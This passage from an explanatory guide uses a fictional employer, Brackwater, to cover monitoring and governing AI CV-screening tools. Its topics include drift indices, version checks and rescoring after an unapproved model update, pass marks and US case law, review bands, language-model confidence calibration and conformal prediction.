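(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

and adds up the results, where ln is the natural logarithm. When a band grows, both factors are positive. When it shrinks, both are negative and their product is again positive, so gains in one band cannot cancel losses in another. If nothing changes, the index is zero.

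Suppose Brackwater runs two campaigns for warehouse staff a year apart, with 2,000 applicants each.

| Score band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
| 40 to 59 | 50% | 45% | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
| 60 or above | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |
| **Index** | | | | | **0.130** |

By convention, a value below 0.1 shows no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one and anything higher a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces these limits to Lewis, a writer on credit scoring. Brackwater's 0.13 would count as a small change, even though the number of people who reached the pass mark of 60 fell by a third, from 600 to 400.

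The limits are conventions because they don't adjust for the number of applicants or bands, both of which affect how large the index gets by chance. With no real change, the index averages roughly (number of bands − 1) × (1 ÷ old number of applicants + 1 ÷ new number). For Brackwater's three bands and two groups of 2,000, that is 0.002, so 0.13 is far beyond chance. With ten bands and two groups of 100 applicants, the average is 0.18, so a small employer that followed the limits would keep investigating random noise. A very large employer could ignore a real shift because its index was only 0.08.

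The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one campaign and occupied in the other, so the employer has to use wider bands. It doesn't show which way the shares moved, so Brackwater would have got the same 0.13 if they had moved the opposite way and more people had passed. An employer should always look at the shares as well, and put the edge of one band at the pass mark.

Brackwater can't tell from an index of 0.13 why the scores fell, but the test set can help. If the 100 test applications now score lower too, something in the tool has changed, even if the identifier is the same. If they score as before, the applicants are probably different. Brackwater should then read some of the new low scorers and add examples of them to the test set. The new website may have attracted less suitable people, in which case the lower scores are right, or the tool may be misreading a kind of CV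 that it rarely processed before.

Similar checks on the inputs can find a fault sooner. A sudden rise in the share of CVs from which the system extracted less than two years' experience would have pointed to the fault that affected Ruth and Daniel.

### A four-day look-back

In a later campaign for complaints handlers, Brackwater's supplier replaces the language model on a Monday morning. At that time, Brackwater compares version identifiers only on Fridays. By that Friday, the unapproved version has run for four days and made 640 decisions (410 rejections and 230 invitations), and all the emails have gone out.

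Brackwater pauses new rejections, and the supplier restores the old model. Every decision carries an identifier, so Brackwater can find the 640 decisions in minutes. Without identifiers, it would know only that the model had changed since its last reliable check, and it would have to reopen every decision made after that check.

It then rescores all 640 applications three times with the approved version, starting from the original CVs in case the update had also changed the extracted fields.

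| Decision by the unapproved version | Result of rescoring | Applicants | What Brackwater does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Below 60 in all three runs | 322 | Lets the rejection stand |
| Rejected | 60 or above in all three runs | 52 | Reopens the application and offers an interview |
| Rejected | On both sides of 60 | 36 | Reopens the application and sends it to a recruiter |
| Invited | Any | 230 | Keeps the invitation and replaces the score |

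A recruiter spends 20 minutes on each of the 36 unclear cases, 12 hours in all, and invites 15 of those applicants. With the 52, that makes 67 people, about one in six of those rejected. The recruiter also reviews anyone among the 322 who has disputed a fact, asked for an accommodation or asked for human review, because a matching score from the approved version doesn't resolve any of those issues.

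Nobody loses an interview, even if the approved version would have rejected them. Brackwater still replaces the scores of the 230 so that nobody benefits in a later ranking from a score the unapproved version inflated.

Brackwater sends the 52 an apology and an interview date. It tells the 36 straight away that it has reopened their applications and when they will hear back, because some may be about to accept another job. It tells the 322, in a shorter message, that an unapproved version of the software scored their application, that rescoring it with the approved version gave the same result, and how to ask for a person to review it.

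Any explanation that Brackwater has already sent the 322 people described the wrong version, so it is worth correcting even though the outcome hasn't changed and the message will disappoint them a second time. If a tenth of them ask for a review, the reviews will take about 11 hours, which is reasonable for telling people the truth about how Brackwater decided.

The look-back would take far more work if the old model no longer existed. Brackwater would have to test and approve another version before rescoring anyone, or have people read all 410 rejected applications, which would take about 137 hours at 20 minutes each.

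### When to stop the tool

The software keeps scoring during a hold, so the queue grows. The complaints-handler campaign produced about 100 rejections a day. At 20 minutes per review, a day's rejections would take more than 30 hours to clear, so a team of three would fall further behind every day. Applicants who wait for weeks may take other jobs, and for them the hold has the same effect as a rejection. Brackwater could limit each hold to five working days, within which it must approve the new version, roll back or stop using the tool.

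Some problems justify stopping at once:

- Brackwater can't establish which version is running.
- The supplier has withdrawn the approved version and the replacement fails the test.
- The test set still gives the wrong results after a roll-back, which means that the fault is somewhere else.
- The approved version itself turns out to reject suitable people for a reason that affects many applicants, such as a penalty for illness, or to cause an unexplained gap between groups.

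The last of these is the most serious, because there is no good version to restore. The 67 people in the look-back lost their interviews because of an unapproved model, and restoring the old one fixed the problem. If the old model had made the same mistakes, Brackwater would have had to reopen every campaign that used it.

Stopping the tool also causes problems, because recruiters would have to read every application themselves, and tired recruiters make mistakes. Brackwater can often stop only part of the tool. If the fit score is faulty, the knock-out questions may still work, and the software can still collect documents and book interviews. Brackwater can also extend the closing date while the supplier finds the fault.

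The person with the power to stop the tool shouldn't also be responsible for filling the posts by the end of the month. Once the duties in Article 26 of the EU's AI Act apply, an employer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the supplier. Before restarting the tool, Brackwater should treat the repaired tool as a new version, add to the test set the applications that exposed the fault, and sign a new approval.

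## Why no single pass mark suits every tool

Each version that Brackwater approves includes a pass mark, which so far has been 60 because that looked reasonable. Whether 60 is reasonable depends on the tool, the job and the people who apply. An employer that copies a pass mark from another tool, or keeps the supplier's default, may get very different results than it expects.

### Three percentages that sound alike

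When a manager says that a screening tool "works at 80%", she could mean any of these:

- **The pass mark**, which is the score an applicant needs.
- **The selection rate**, which is the share of applicants who reach that score.
- **The accuracy** that the tool must show in a trial before the employer uses it.

A pass mark of 80 rejects more people than a pass mark of 60 would. It doesn't mean that the tool is 80% accurate or that 80% of applicants will pass. A score of 80 means an applicant has an 80% chance of being able to do the job only if the score is calibrated, that is, if the supplier has checked it against results so that it can be read as a probability.

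Suppose two suppliers each offer Brackwater a tool for its customer-service campaign, which has 5,000 applicants, 1,500 of whom could do the job. Both tools score applicants from 0 to 100 and come with a pass mark of 60. Tool A passes 80% of the able applicants and 10% of the rest. Tool B passes 50% of the able applicants and 20% of the rest.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicants who pass | 1,200 | 750 |
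| Other applicants who pass | 350 | 700 |
| Total who pass | 1,550 | 1,450 |
| Selection rate | 31% | 29% |
| Able applicants rejected | 300 | 750 |
| Share of those passed who are able | 77% | 52% |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 87% | 71% |

Tool B rejects two and a half times as many able people as Tool A, and nearly half of the applicants it sends to interview can't do the job. Its accuracy is 71%, only one point higher than if it rejected everybody. A manager who looked only at the pass mark and the selection rate, which are similar for both tools, would miss these differences.

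Moving the pass mark can't make Tool B perform as well as Tool A. Suppose that on Tool B the able applicants score 60 on average and the others 50, and that each group's scores form a bell curve with about two-thirds of people within 12 points of the average. Those figures produce the 50% and 20% pass rates above. If Brackwater lowers the pass mark to 50, 80% of the able applicants pass, as they do with Tool A, but so do half of the others. In total, 2,950 people pass, and 41% of them are able.

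### The same tool with different applicants

Brackwater then uses Tool A for a technical support job. Again 5,000 people apply, but only 250 of them (5%) can do the job. If Tool A still passes 80% of the able applicants and 10% of the rest, 200 able applicants and 475 others reach the pass mark of 60. Only about 30% of the 675 who pass can do the job.

Tool A distinguishes between the two groups as well as before, but there are now so many more unsuitable people that a tenth of them outnumber the able ones. Its accuracy even rises, to 89.5%, because most decisions are now easy rejections. A supplier's claim that "77% of the people we pass can do the job" is therefore true only of applicants like those the supplier tested. The two rates used to calculate that figure, 80% and 10%, are more useful to a new customer, though they can also change if the new applicants differ in other ways.

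A sensible condition for buying a tool limits each kind of error. For example, it might require the tool to pass at least 75% of able applicants and no more than 15% of the others. To test that, Brackwater could interview 200 randomly chosen applicants whatever their scores, which would take 67 hours at 20 minutes each. About 60 of them would be able. If the tool had passed 48 of those 60, its estimated pass rate for able applicants would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The trial could distinguish Tool A from Tool B, but it couldn't show that Tool A meets the 75% limit. Halving the margin would take four times as many interviews.

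### What the job requires: the Angoff method

Setting a pass mark should start with the job. The *Cut Scores Primer*, a guide for educational tests from the large American testing organisation ETS, describes setting a pass mark as a judgement that qualified people make in several stages, following an accepted method. One of the most widely used methods is named after the psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971.

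A panel of people who know the job pictures a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough. Working separately, each judge estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The average of all the estimates is the pass mark. Suppose three of Brackwater's team leaders do this for a four-question test:

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
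| Read a customer's bill | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Work out a partial refund | 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Choose a reply to an angry caller | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| Spot a breach of privacy | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| **Pass mark** | | | | **64%** |

On a 40-question test with the same mix, the borderline candidate would get 25.5 answers right, so the pass mark would be 26. If Brackwater replaced the privacy questions with ones that 90% of borderline candidates could answer, the average would rise to 76% and the pass mark to 31. An easier test needs a higher pass mark to keep the same standard. The North Carolina Office of EMS, which runs the state's examinations for emergency medical staff, gives the same reason for varying its pass marks from exam to exam.

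Judges tend to overestimate how a borderline person will do on hard questions and underestimate it on easy ones, which pushes the pass mark for a hard test too high. It helps to compare the judges' ratings with how real people have done. The *ASI Angoff Article* (2021) from BCRSP, which certifies safety professionals in Canada, describes combining the ratings with other evidence, such as how candidates performed on earlier exams and how new graduates have prepared.

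The Angoff method suits tests made up of separate questions, not a fit score that a language model assigns to a whole CV. Brackwater can instead ask the team leaders to read 100 old applications without seeing the scores and sort them into people who could do the job and people who couldn't. It then looks for the score that best separates the two groups. The result depends on the team leaders' judgement. If they mark applicants down for a year out of work as heavily as the software does, they will confirm a pass mark that shuts Ruth out.

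### Whether scores predict performance: the Taylor–Russell tables

A well-chosen pass mark is of little use if the scores are unrelated to job performance. In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that show how much an employer gains from a test. The tables use three numbers: the share of applicants who are able to do the job, the selection rate, and the correlation between scores and job performance, which is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if it is perfect.

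For Brackwater's customer-service campaign, where 30% are able, the tables give these shares of able people among those who pass:

| Selection rate | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 43% | 52% |
| 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% |

If the test scores don't predict ability, about 30% of the people Brackwater passes will be able, the same share as among all applicants. If the scores do predict ability, a higher pass mark raises that share but also rejects more able people. With a correlation of 0.3 and a selection rate of 30%, 1,500 people pass, including about 645 who are able. At a selection rate of 10%, about 250 able people pass and 1,250 able people are rejected. If 95% of applicants passed, no more than 32% of them could be able, even with a perfect test.

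Tool B's results are about what a correlation of 0.5 would produce, which is good for a hiring test. Tool A's results would need a correlation of nearly 0.9, which few if any hiring tests come close to. Tool A is a convenient example, but a real supplier that promised such figures would need to explain how it measured them.

An employer that measures the correlation only among the people it hired, who all scored fairly high, will tend to get a lower figure than it would for all applicants, so it could reject a useful tool. The tables are also calculated as if everyone is either able or not, and as if everyone offered a job accepts it.

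### How far a score can be off

The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a person's score on one occasion and the average they would get if they took the same test many times. An employer calculates it by multiplying the standard deviation (the typical distance of applicants' scores from the average) by the square root of 1 minus the test's reliability. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely repeated scores for the same people agree.

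Suppose the standard deviation on Brackwater's present tool is 15 and its reliability is 0.84. The standard error of measurement is then 15 × √(1 − 0.84) = 6 points. An applicant whose long-run average is 57 would reach the pass mark of 60 on about 31% of attempts, and an applicant whose average is 63 would miss it just as often. Lowering the pass mark to 54 would move these errors to other applicants, though there will be fewer errors if the employer sets the mark where few applicants score. An employer can also have a person decide the cases near the pass mark.

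The standard error covers only errors that vary from one scoring to the next, so it leaves out mistakes like the misreading of Ruth's dates.

### Vacancies and the cost of each error

Suppose a wasted first interview costs Brackwater £40, and losing an able applicant costs £160 in delay and extra advertising. If an applicant has a probability *p* of being able, the expected cost is £40 × (1 − *p*) for inviting them and £160 × *p* for rejecting them. These are equal when *p* is 0.2, so Brackwater should interview anyone with at least a 20% chance of being able. In general, the break-even probability is the cost of a false advance divided by the combined cost of a false advance and a false rejection. If the score decided who got the job, a false advance might cost nine times as much as a false rejection, which would raise the break-even probability to 90%.

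Neither tool's scores are calibrated, so Brackwater has to find the score at which one applicant in five is able. For Tool B, it can use the bell curves described earlier. For Tool A, the able applicants average about 70 and the others 45, with the same spread.

| Tool and applicants | Lowest score at which a fifth are able | Number who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A, 30% able | 55 | About 2,050 |
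| Tool B, 30% able | 48 | About 3,240 |
| Tool A, 5% able | 67 | About 310 |

The costs are the same throughout, but the right pass mark ranges from 48 to 67. None of the three is 60.

Vacancies also matter, because Brackwater may not have time to interview 3,240 people. Raising Tool B's pass mark would shorten the list, but it would also reject more of the able applicants, so a better tool is probably the better solution.

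The £160 is also open to argument. If Brackwater has 60 vacancies and over a thousand able applicants, losing one able applicant costs it almost nothing, so a calculation that counts only its own costs will always favour a high pass mark. But the rejected applicant loses the chance of a job. How much weight to give that loss is a value judgement, and the person who signs off the pass mark should record what they decided.

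### What American courts have required

US courts have examined pass marks most closely where a mark excluded a larger share of one group than another, for example when one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 then requires the employer to show that the mark is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If a pass mark affects all groups alike, rejected applicants have no claim of this kind under Title VII, however arbitrary the mark is.

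The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued by federal agencies in 1978, state in section 5(H) that a pass mark should normally be "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force" (reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies*, 2008). The section allows a higher mark where the employer ranks applicants with a properly validated test and those below the higher mark would have little or no chance of a job, though the employer should still consider the effect on different groups. In October 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version of the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), but the court decisions interpret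 Title VII itself.

In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, considered a pass mark based only on vacancies. The case concerned a 100-question test that 36,797 people took in June 1979 to join the New York City police. The department expected to hire 4,000 officers and thought that one in three of those who passed would get through the later checks, so it needed 12,000 passes. It set the pass mark at 94, the score of the 12,000th candidate. Among those who had stated their race, 45.9% of White applicants passed, compared with 20.5% of Hispanic and 17% of Black applicants.

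The court found that the test might have been good enough to use, but not with that pass mark. The city had chosen the mark to produce the right number of passes and had no independent reason to think that someone who scored 93 couldn't do the job. It could have used a professional estimate of the ability required, or at least looked for a natural break in the scores.

The judges also calculated that the error of measurement for a score of 94 on a test of this length is 2.4 points, so an applicant's score on an equivalent test could easily differ by two or three. This mattered because 10,731 people, 29% of the total, had scored within two points of 94. If the scores had been evenly spread, only about 1,800 would have been that close. The court suggested adding questions as one remedy. With 200 questions, the error at the same score level would fall to about 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

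Brackwater would repeat the police department's mistake if a hiring manager raised the pass mark from 60 to 65 because the interview diary was full.

Nineteen years later, the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, set a stricter test in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999). The transit authority (SEPTA) required its police applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Almost 60% of men passed, but only 12% of women. Experienced officers had suggested a mile in 11.78 minutes in full gear, but SEPTA's expert thought anyone could manage that and proposed the harder run.

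SEPTA defended the pass mark on its fitness test with statistics showing that fitter officers made more arrests. The court replied that this reasoning would justify any pass mark, since a higher one would produce even fitter officers. A mark that excludes more of one group than another has to measure "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job". There was some evidence that SEPTA's mark didn't do this. SEPTA had promoted serving officers who failed the test, and a woman it had hired by mistake after she failed the run went on to win commendations.

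The case returned to the trial court, which upheld the same 12-minute pass mark, and a divided Third Circuit agreed in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002). One study had compared results on the run with 12 standards for police tasks. People who passed the run met the standards 70% to 90% of the time, and people who failed it 5% to 20% of the time. The women who sued argued that a mark isn't a true minimum if some people below it can do the job. The majority thought this argument would make almost any mark unlawful, and took "minimum" to mean a level at which someone is likely to be able to do the job. It also relied on the risk to the public and on evidence that nearly all the women who trained for the run could pass it. Judge McKee, dissenting, pointed out that serving officers had regularly fallen below the standard without any demonstrated harm to public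 safety.

The majority's reading of "minimum" seems right, because every test fails some people who could have done the job. Its evidence for the 12-minute limit is weaker. Comparing everyone who passed with everyone who failed groups people who missed by five seconds with people who missed by five minutes, so a limit of 12 and a half minutes might have looked just as good. To defend a particular pass mark, an employer needs to know how well people who fall just short of it do the job.

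Neither case involved software, but the same reasoning applies to a screening tool whose pass mark excludes more of one group. Brackwater could support its pass mark with the team leaders' ratings, or with results for applicants who scored in the fifties. If it had kept the supplier's default, it would have no evidence of its own.

### A fixed mark or a ranking

Instead of setting a pass mark, an employer can rank applicants by score and take as many from the top as it needs. A fixed mark is more consistent, because an applicant's result doesn't depend on who else applied or on which day a recruiter read the CV. If the employer writes the mark down before the campaign opens, a manager also can't lower it for a friend without leaving a record.

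The consistency lasts only while the scores mean the same thing, so Brackwater has to check the pass mark each time it approves a new version of the tool.

A ranking protects better than a fixed pass mark against tricks that every applicant uses, but worse against tricks that only some use. If every applicant gained five points by having a chatbot rewrite their CV, a pass mark of 60 would admit everyone who used to score 55 or more, while a ranking would pick the same people as before. If only half of them did it, the ranking would push honest applicants down the list, but an honest applicant with 62 would still clear the fixed mark.

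A fixed mark can also pass more people than the employer can interview. Suppose Brackwater uses Tool A with a pass mark of 55, so that about 2,050 people pass, but it can interview only 600. It could interview the 600 with the highest scores or draw 600 names at random. About 570 of the top 600 would be able, compared with 393 of the 600 drawn at random. With Tool B and its mark of 48, ranking would yield about 372 able people and a random draw 233. Ranking helps with either tool, but a random draw with Tool A yields more able people than ranking with Tool B, so the quality of the tool matters more here than how Brackwater picks from the list.

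Section 5(G) of the Guidelines warns that evidence good enough to support a pass mark may not be good enough to support ranking. In *Cuesta v. New York Office of Court Administration*, a judge who had already upheld a pass mark still had to decide separately whether the employer could rank those who passed by score. The Second Circuit had said that if a ranking widens the gap between racial groups, the employer must show that differences of one or two points reflect differences in job performance.

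With a standard error of 6 points, it is hard to tell applicants with close scores apart. If one applicant scores a point more than another, the chance that she really has the higher long-run average is only about 54%. If she scores 15 points more, it is about 95%. Small differences in score decide who gets a place only when applicants are bunched together, as the New York police applicants were. More than 2,000 had scored 97, and a training class had room for about 400. The city's lawyers told the court that the city would draw names at random in such a case.

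The court accepted random selection among people who pass, but didn't require it. Many applicants would probably dislike being chosen at random. Ruth might prefer it, since her corrected score of 63 gives her a 29% chance in a draw among 2,050 people but no chance in a ranking where the 600th person has about 74.

Brackwater can combine the methods by setting a minimum score based on the job and the consequences of error, then grouping those who pass into bands about 15 points wide, so that any difference between people in the middle of neighbouring bands is likely to be real. It interviews everyone in the top band, then fills the remaining places by drawing names at random from the next band. Two applicants on either side of a boundary may still be only one point apart. Narrower bands would create more of these boundaries, so the bands should be no narrower than the evidence supports.

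## Choosing which scores go to a person

With a single pass mark, the tool decides every case, including those where the score is little help. An employer can instead set two marks. The tool rejects everyone below the lower mark and advances everyone above the upper one, and a person decides about those in between, a range called the review band. In the UK, applicants outside the band still get a decision made by software alone, and they keep the legal safeguards that apply to such decisions.

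If its scores are calibrated, an employer can set the band by comparing what each choice is likely to cost. This is better than setting it by feel, at perhaps ten points either side of the pass mark. Suppose Brackwater replaces its tool with one that gives every applicant a calibrated score *p* between 0 and 1.

### Two marks from three costs

In 1970 Chow worked out when a machine that sorts things into categories should decline to decide. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, restate his rule for the case where every wrong decision carries a penalty of 1 and every refusal to decide carries a penalty of *c*, which is less than a half. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answers no if it is below *c*, and otherwise declines to decide.

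Brackwater estimates that a false rejection (*F*) costs £200 and a false advance (*A*) costs £50. These figures are slightly higher than its earlier estimates but in the same ratio. A review (*R*) costs £10, which is 20 minutes of a recruiter's time at £30 an hour. If reviewers never make mistakes, a review costs *R* whatever the score. As with a single pass mark, the expected cost for an applicant with score *p* is *p* × *F* for an automatic rejection and (1 − *p*) × *A* for an automatic advance.

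Rejecting is cheaper than reviewing when *p* × *F* < *R*, so the lower mark is *R* ÷ *F* = 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05. Advancing is cheaper than reviewing when (1 − *p*) × *A* < *R*, so the upper mark is 1 − *R* ÷ *A* = 1 − 10 ÷ 50 = 0.80. Setting *F* and *A* to 1 and *R* to *c* gives Chow's rule again.

If a review costs £40, which is *F* × *A* ÷ (*F* + *A*), the two marks meet at 0.20, the break-even probability that Brackwater found for a single pass mark. As reviews get cheaper, the band widens around that point, mostly upwards. A wasted interview costs five times as much as a review, so it pays to check even someone who is 75% likely to be able.

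### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now suppose that reviewers turn down 20% of the able applicants they see and advance 20% of the others. Call this error rate *e*. A review then costs *R* + *e* × *p* × *F* + *e* × (1 − *p*) × *A*. Comparing that with the cost of each automatic decision and solving for *p* gives:

- lower mark = (*R* + *eA*) ÷ ((1 − *e*)*F* + *eA*) = 20 ÷ 170 ≈ 0.12
- upper mark = ((1 − *e*)*A* − *R*) ÷ ((1 − *e*)*A* + *eF*) = 30 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.38

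| Score | Reject automatically | Advance automatically | Review, no mistakes | Review, 20% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | £6 | £48.50 | £10 | £20.90 |
| 0.10 | £20 | £45 | £10 | £23 |
| 0.20 | £40 | £40 | £10 | £26 |
| 0.50 | £100 | £25 | £10 | £35 |
| 0.90 | £180 | £5 | £10 | £47 |

The upper mark moves much further than the lower one because a reviewer's worst mistake is rejecting an able person, and many high scorers are able. An applicant who scores 0.50 is better off if the tool advances her than if she goes to a reviewer who might wrongly reject her.

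An applicant with a score of 0.10 is worse off when reviewers make mistakes, because she is rejected automatically instead of getting the review she would have had with perfect reviewers. Training reviewers would be more sensible than treating this as a reason to save money with bad ones. If reviewers misjudged 37.5% of each kind of applicant, the review band would disappear, and any reviews Brackwater paid for would produce decisions no better than the tool's.

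The formulas treat *R* as fixed, but a review costs more when there is a queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of systems that pass cases to experts with limited time, includes the cost of waiting as well as the cost of the expert's work. If a backlog pushed Brackwater's *R* from £10 to £25, the review band with perfect reviewers would be 0.125 to 0.50. It is fairer to estimate the workload before the campaign opens and fix the band until it closes. If Brackwater recalculated the band every morning, two people with the same score could be treated differently because one applied in a busy week.

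### Checking calibration

All of this assumes that about 30% of applicants who score 0.30 are able. To check this, Brackwater can interview a random sample, as it would when choosing a tool, then group the applicants by score and compare each group's interview results with its scores. The interviewers shouldn't see the scores. Interviewing 400 people for 20 minutes each would take about 133 hours.

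| Score | Applicants | Average score | Able | Share able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 240 | 0.02 | 5 | 2% |
| 0.05 to 0.40 | 40 | 0.20 | 12 | 30% |
| 0.40 to 0.80 | 40 | 0.60 | 20 | 50% |
| Above 0.80 | 80 | 0.90 | 68 | 85% |

The scores add up to about 109 able people and Brackwater found 105, so the tool looks nearly right on average, but there are gaps of ten percentage points in the middle groups and five in the top group. Researchers often summarise these gaps as the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of people in each group. Here it is (240 × 0 + 40 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.05) ÷ 400 = 0.03.

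Some or all of that could be chance, because with 12 able people out of 40, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. A trial of this size will reveal bad calibration but is too small to confirm that a tool is well calibrated. If a larger trial showed the same pattern, Brackwater could convert each score to the share of applicants scoring near it who proved able, then test the conversion on different applicants.

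The scores need to be accurate only near the marks. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of each mark a case falls, so it makes no difference whether an applicant's true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Brackwater should therefore collect most of its evidence around 0.05 and 0.80. It can also choose its marks without estimating probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody knows the exact probabilities that Chow's rule requires, and describes a method that picks the pair of marks with the lowest total cost. Brackwater could do the same by trying pairs of marks on its 400 interviewed applicants.

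Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. If a tool gave every applicant a score of 0.30 and 30% of them were able, it would be perfectly calibrated, and all 5,000 applications would fall in the band.

### Why a language model's confidence is a weak guide

A supplier whose tool uses a language model may ask the model how confident it is and send low-confidence cases to a person. This is easy to build, but models tend to overstate their confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions from six sets in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct.

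The gap between stated confidence and accuracy was widest on hard questions. In one set, the models guessed how long a person would live and gave the probability that the guess was close enough. When that meant within a year, they gave 34%, but the true probability was under 10%. On two sets of easier questions they were mostly underconfident. So a tool that refers cases below a threshold such as 80% confidence would tend to refer too many easy cases and too few hard ones. Models built to reason step by step did much better on the lifespan questions, with a calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. Confidence also rose with accuracy overall, so it is still of some use. But the ordinary chat models gave round numbers about nine times in ten, which makes it hard to set a threshold at 0.12.

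Newer and better models don't necessarily state their confidence more accurately. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 leading models, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The test used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% gets 0.1875. Several models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal workings contain fairly accurate information about whether their answers are right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Reading that information requires access to those internal workings, which an employer that buys a finished product usually doesn't have.

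Scores out of 100 aren't comparable between models either. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four models judge 210 CVs for 14 jobs, once by giving a score and once by saying whether to shortlist. The pass mark that best matched each model's own shortlist was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. A review band from 50 to 70 would include the pass marks of only the first two models. The yes-or-no answers were worse because they hid real differences. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the CV every time. They recommend a small pilot for each job.

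Letting the model decline to choose isn't a reliable way to decide which cases go to a person. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better of two CVs in 96% of pairs, but the models in the study often chose between equally good CVs instead of declining.

An employer can test whether the cases flagged as uncertain contain more mistakes than the rest. *CreateScore* (Roy, 2026) reports such a test on 200 synthetic CVs. A small model judged each CV on five criteria, and a statistical model of its uncertainty selected which judgements to send to a larger model. Of 305 judgements in the test, 68 went to the larger model. The two models disagreed on 16.2% of those and on 19.4% of the judgements that stayed with the small model, so picking 68 at random would have worked just as well. The larger model isn't a human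 reviewer and may be wrong itself, but the test is cheap, and a supplier that offers uncertainty-based referral should be able to show its own results.

### Sending cases where people do better

A band sends a case to a person because the tool is unsure, even if the person would be no surer. Learning to defer is a group of methods that compare the tool with the person. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains that when all mistakes are equally serious, the best rule is to hand over a case whenever the person is more likely than the tool to be right. Suppose the tool is right about 70% of former soldiers and 70% of school leavers, while recruiters are right about 90% of the former soldiers and 60% of the school leavers. Only the former soldiers' applications should then go to a recruiter. A band based on the tool's confidence would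 treat both groups alike.

To use this, Brackwater would need enough past cases, with the recruiters' decisions and the right answers, to see where its recruiters do well. Nalisnick and colleagues also prove that the program assigning the cases needs fairly precise information about where each side is better. That becomes impossible when the person relies on information the system doesn't have. A recruiter may be good at judging career changers because she phones them, and the CV doesn't show which calls will be informative. A few written triggers for the kinds of CV the tool handles badly would give most employers much of the benefit.

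It is sometimes better for a person to give the machine missing information than to take over the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes cases where a machine and an expert each have half of the relevant information, and the machine could decide perfectly if it also had the expert's half. Passing the case to whichever is better alone leaves the other's half unused. Daniel's recruiter supplied information in a similar way when she corrected his dates and ran the score again instead of replacing it with her own opinion.

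### Limiting errors with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any score, calibrated or not. It compares new applicants with past ones whose results are known, and limits the share of errors in a group. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, use it to limit the proportion of unqualified people on a shortlist, and show that the method can be reversed to limit the proportion of qualified people among those screened out.

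Suppose Brackwater wants no more than 3% of its automatic rejections to be able people. It starts with its 400 interviewed applicants and tries a lower mark of 0.05:

1. Five able people among the 400 scored below 0.05. The method adds one, as a margin for the limited data, and divides by 401, which gives 1.5%.
2. Applied to 5,000 new applicants, 1.5% is about 75 able people below the mark.
3. If 3,000 new applicants score below 0.05, then 75 ÷ 3,000 = 2.5%, which is within the limit.

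Brackwater then tries 0.08. If seven able people and 3,100 new applicants scored below that, the estimate is 8 ÷ 401 × 5,000 ÷ 3,100 = 3.2%. This is too high, so the mark goes somewhere between 0.05 and 0.08.

Jin and Candès tried the shortlist version on records of 215 job applicants, and the average error stayed within each of the limits tested (10%, 20% and 50%). The records showed only who had received an offer, so "qualified" meant that past recruiters had chosen the person, rightly or wrongly. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) extends the idea to applicants who arrive one at a time, and its method kept errors close to a 20% target on a recruitment dataset of 1,500 entries.

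The 3% is an average over many campaigns, so any one campaign can exceed it. It also holds only if new applicants resemble past ones, so if the applicants change, Brackwater needs new interviews before it can rely on the limit. Even if the rate is 3% across all rejections, it could be 20% among the rejections in one small group.

### When a band helps some groups more than others

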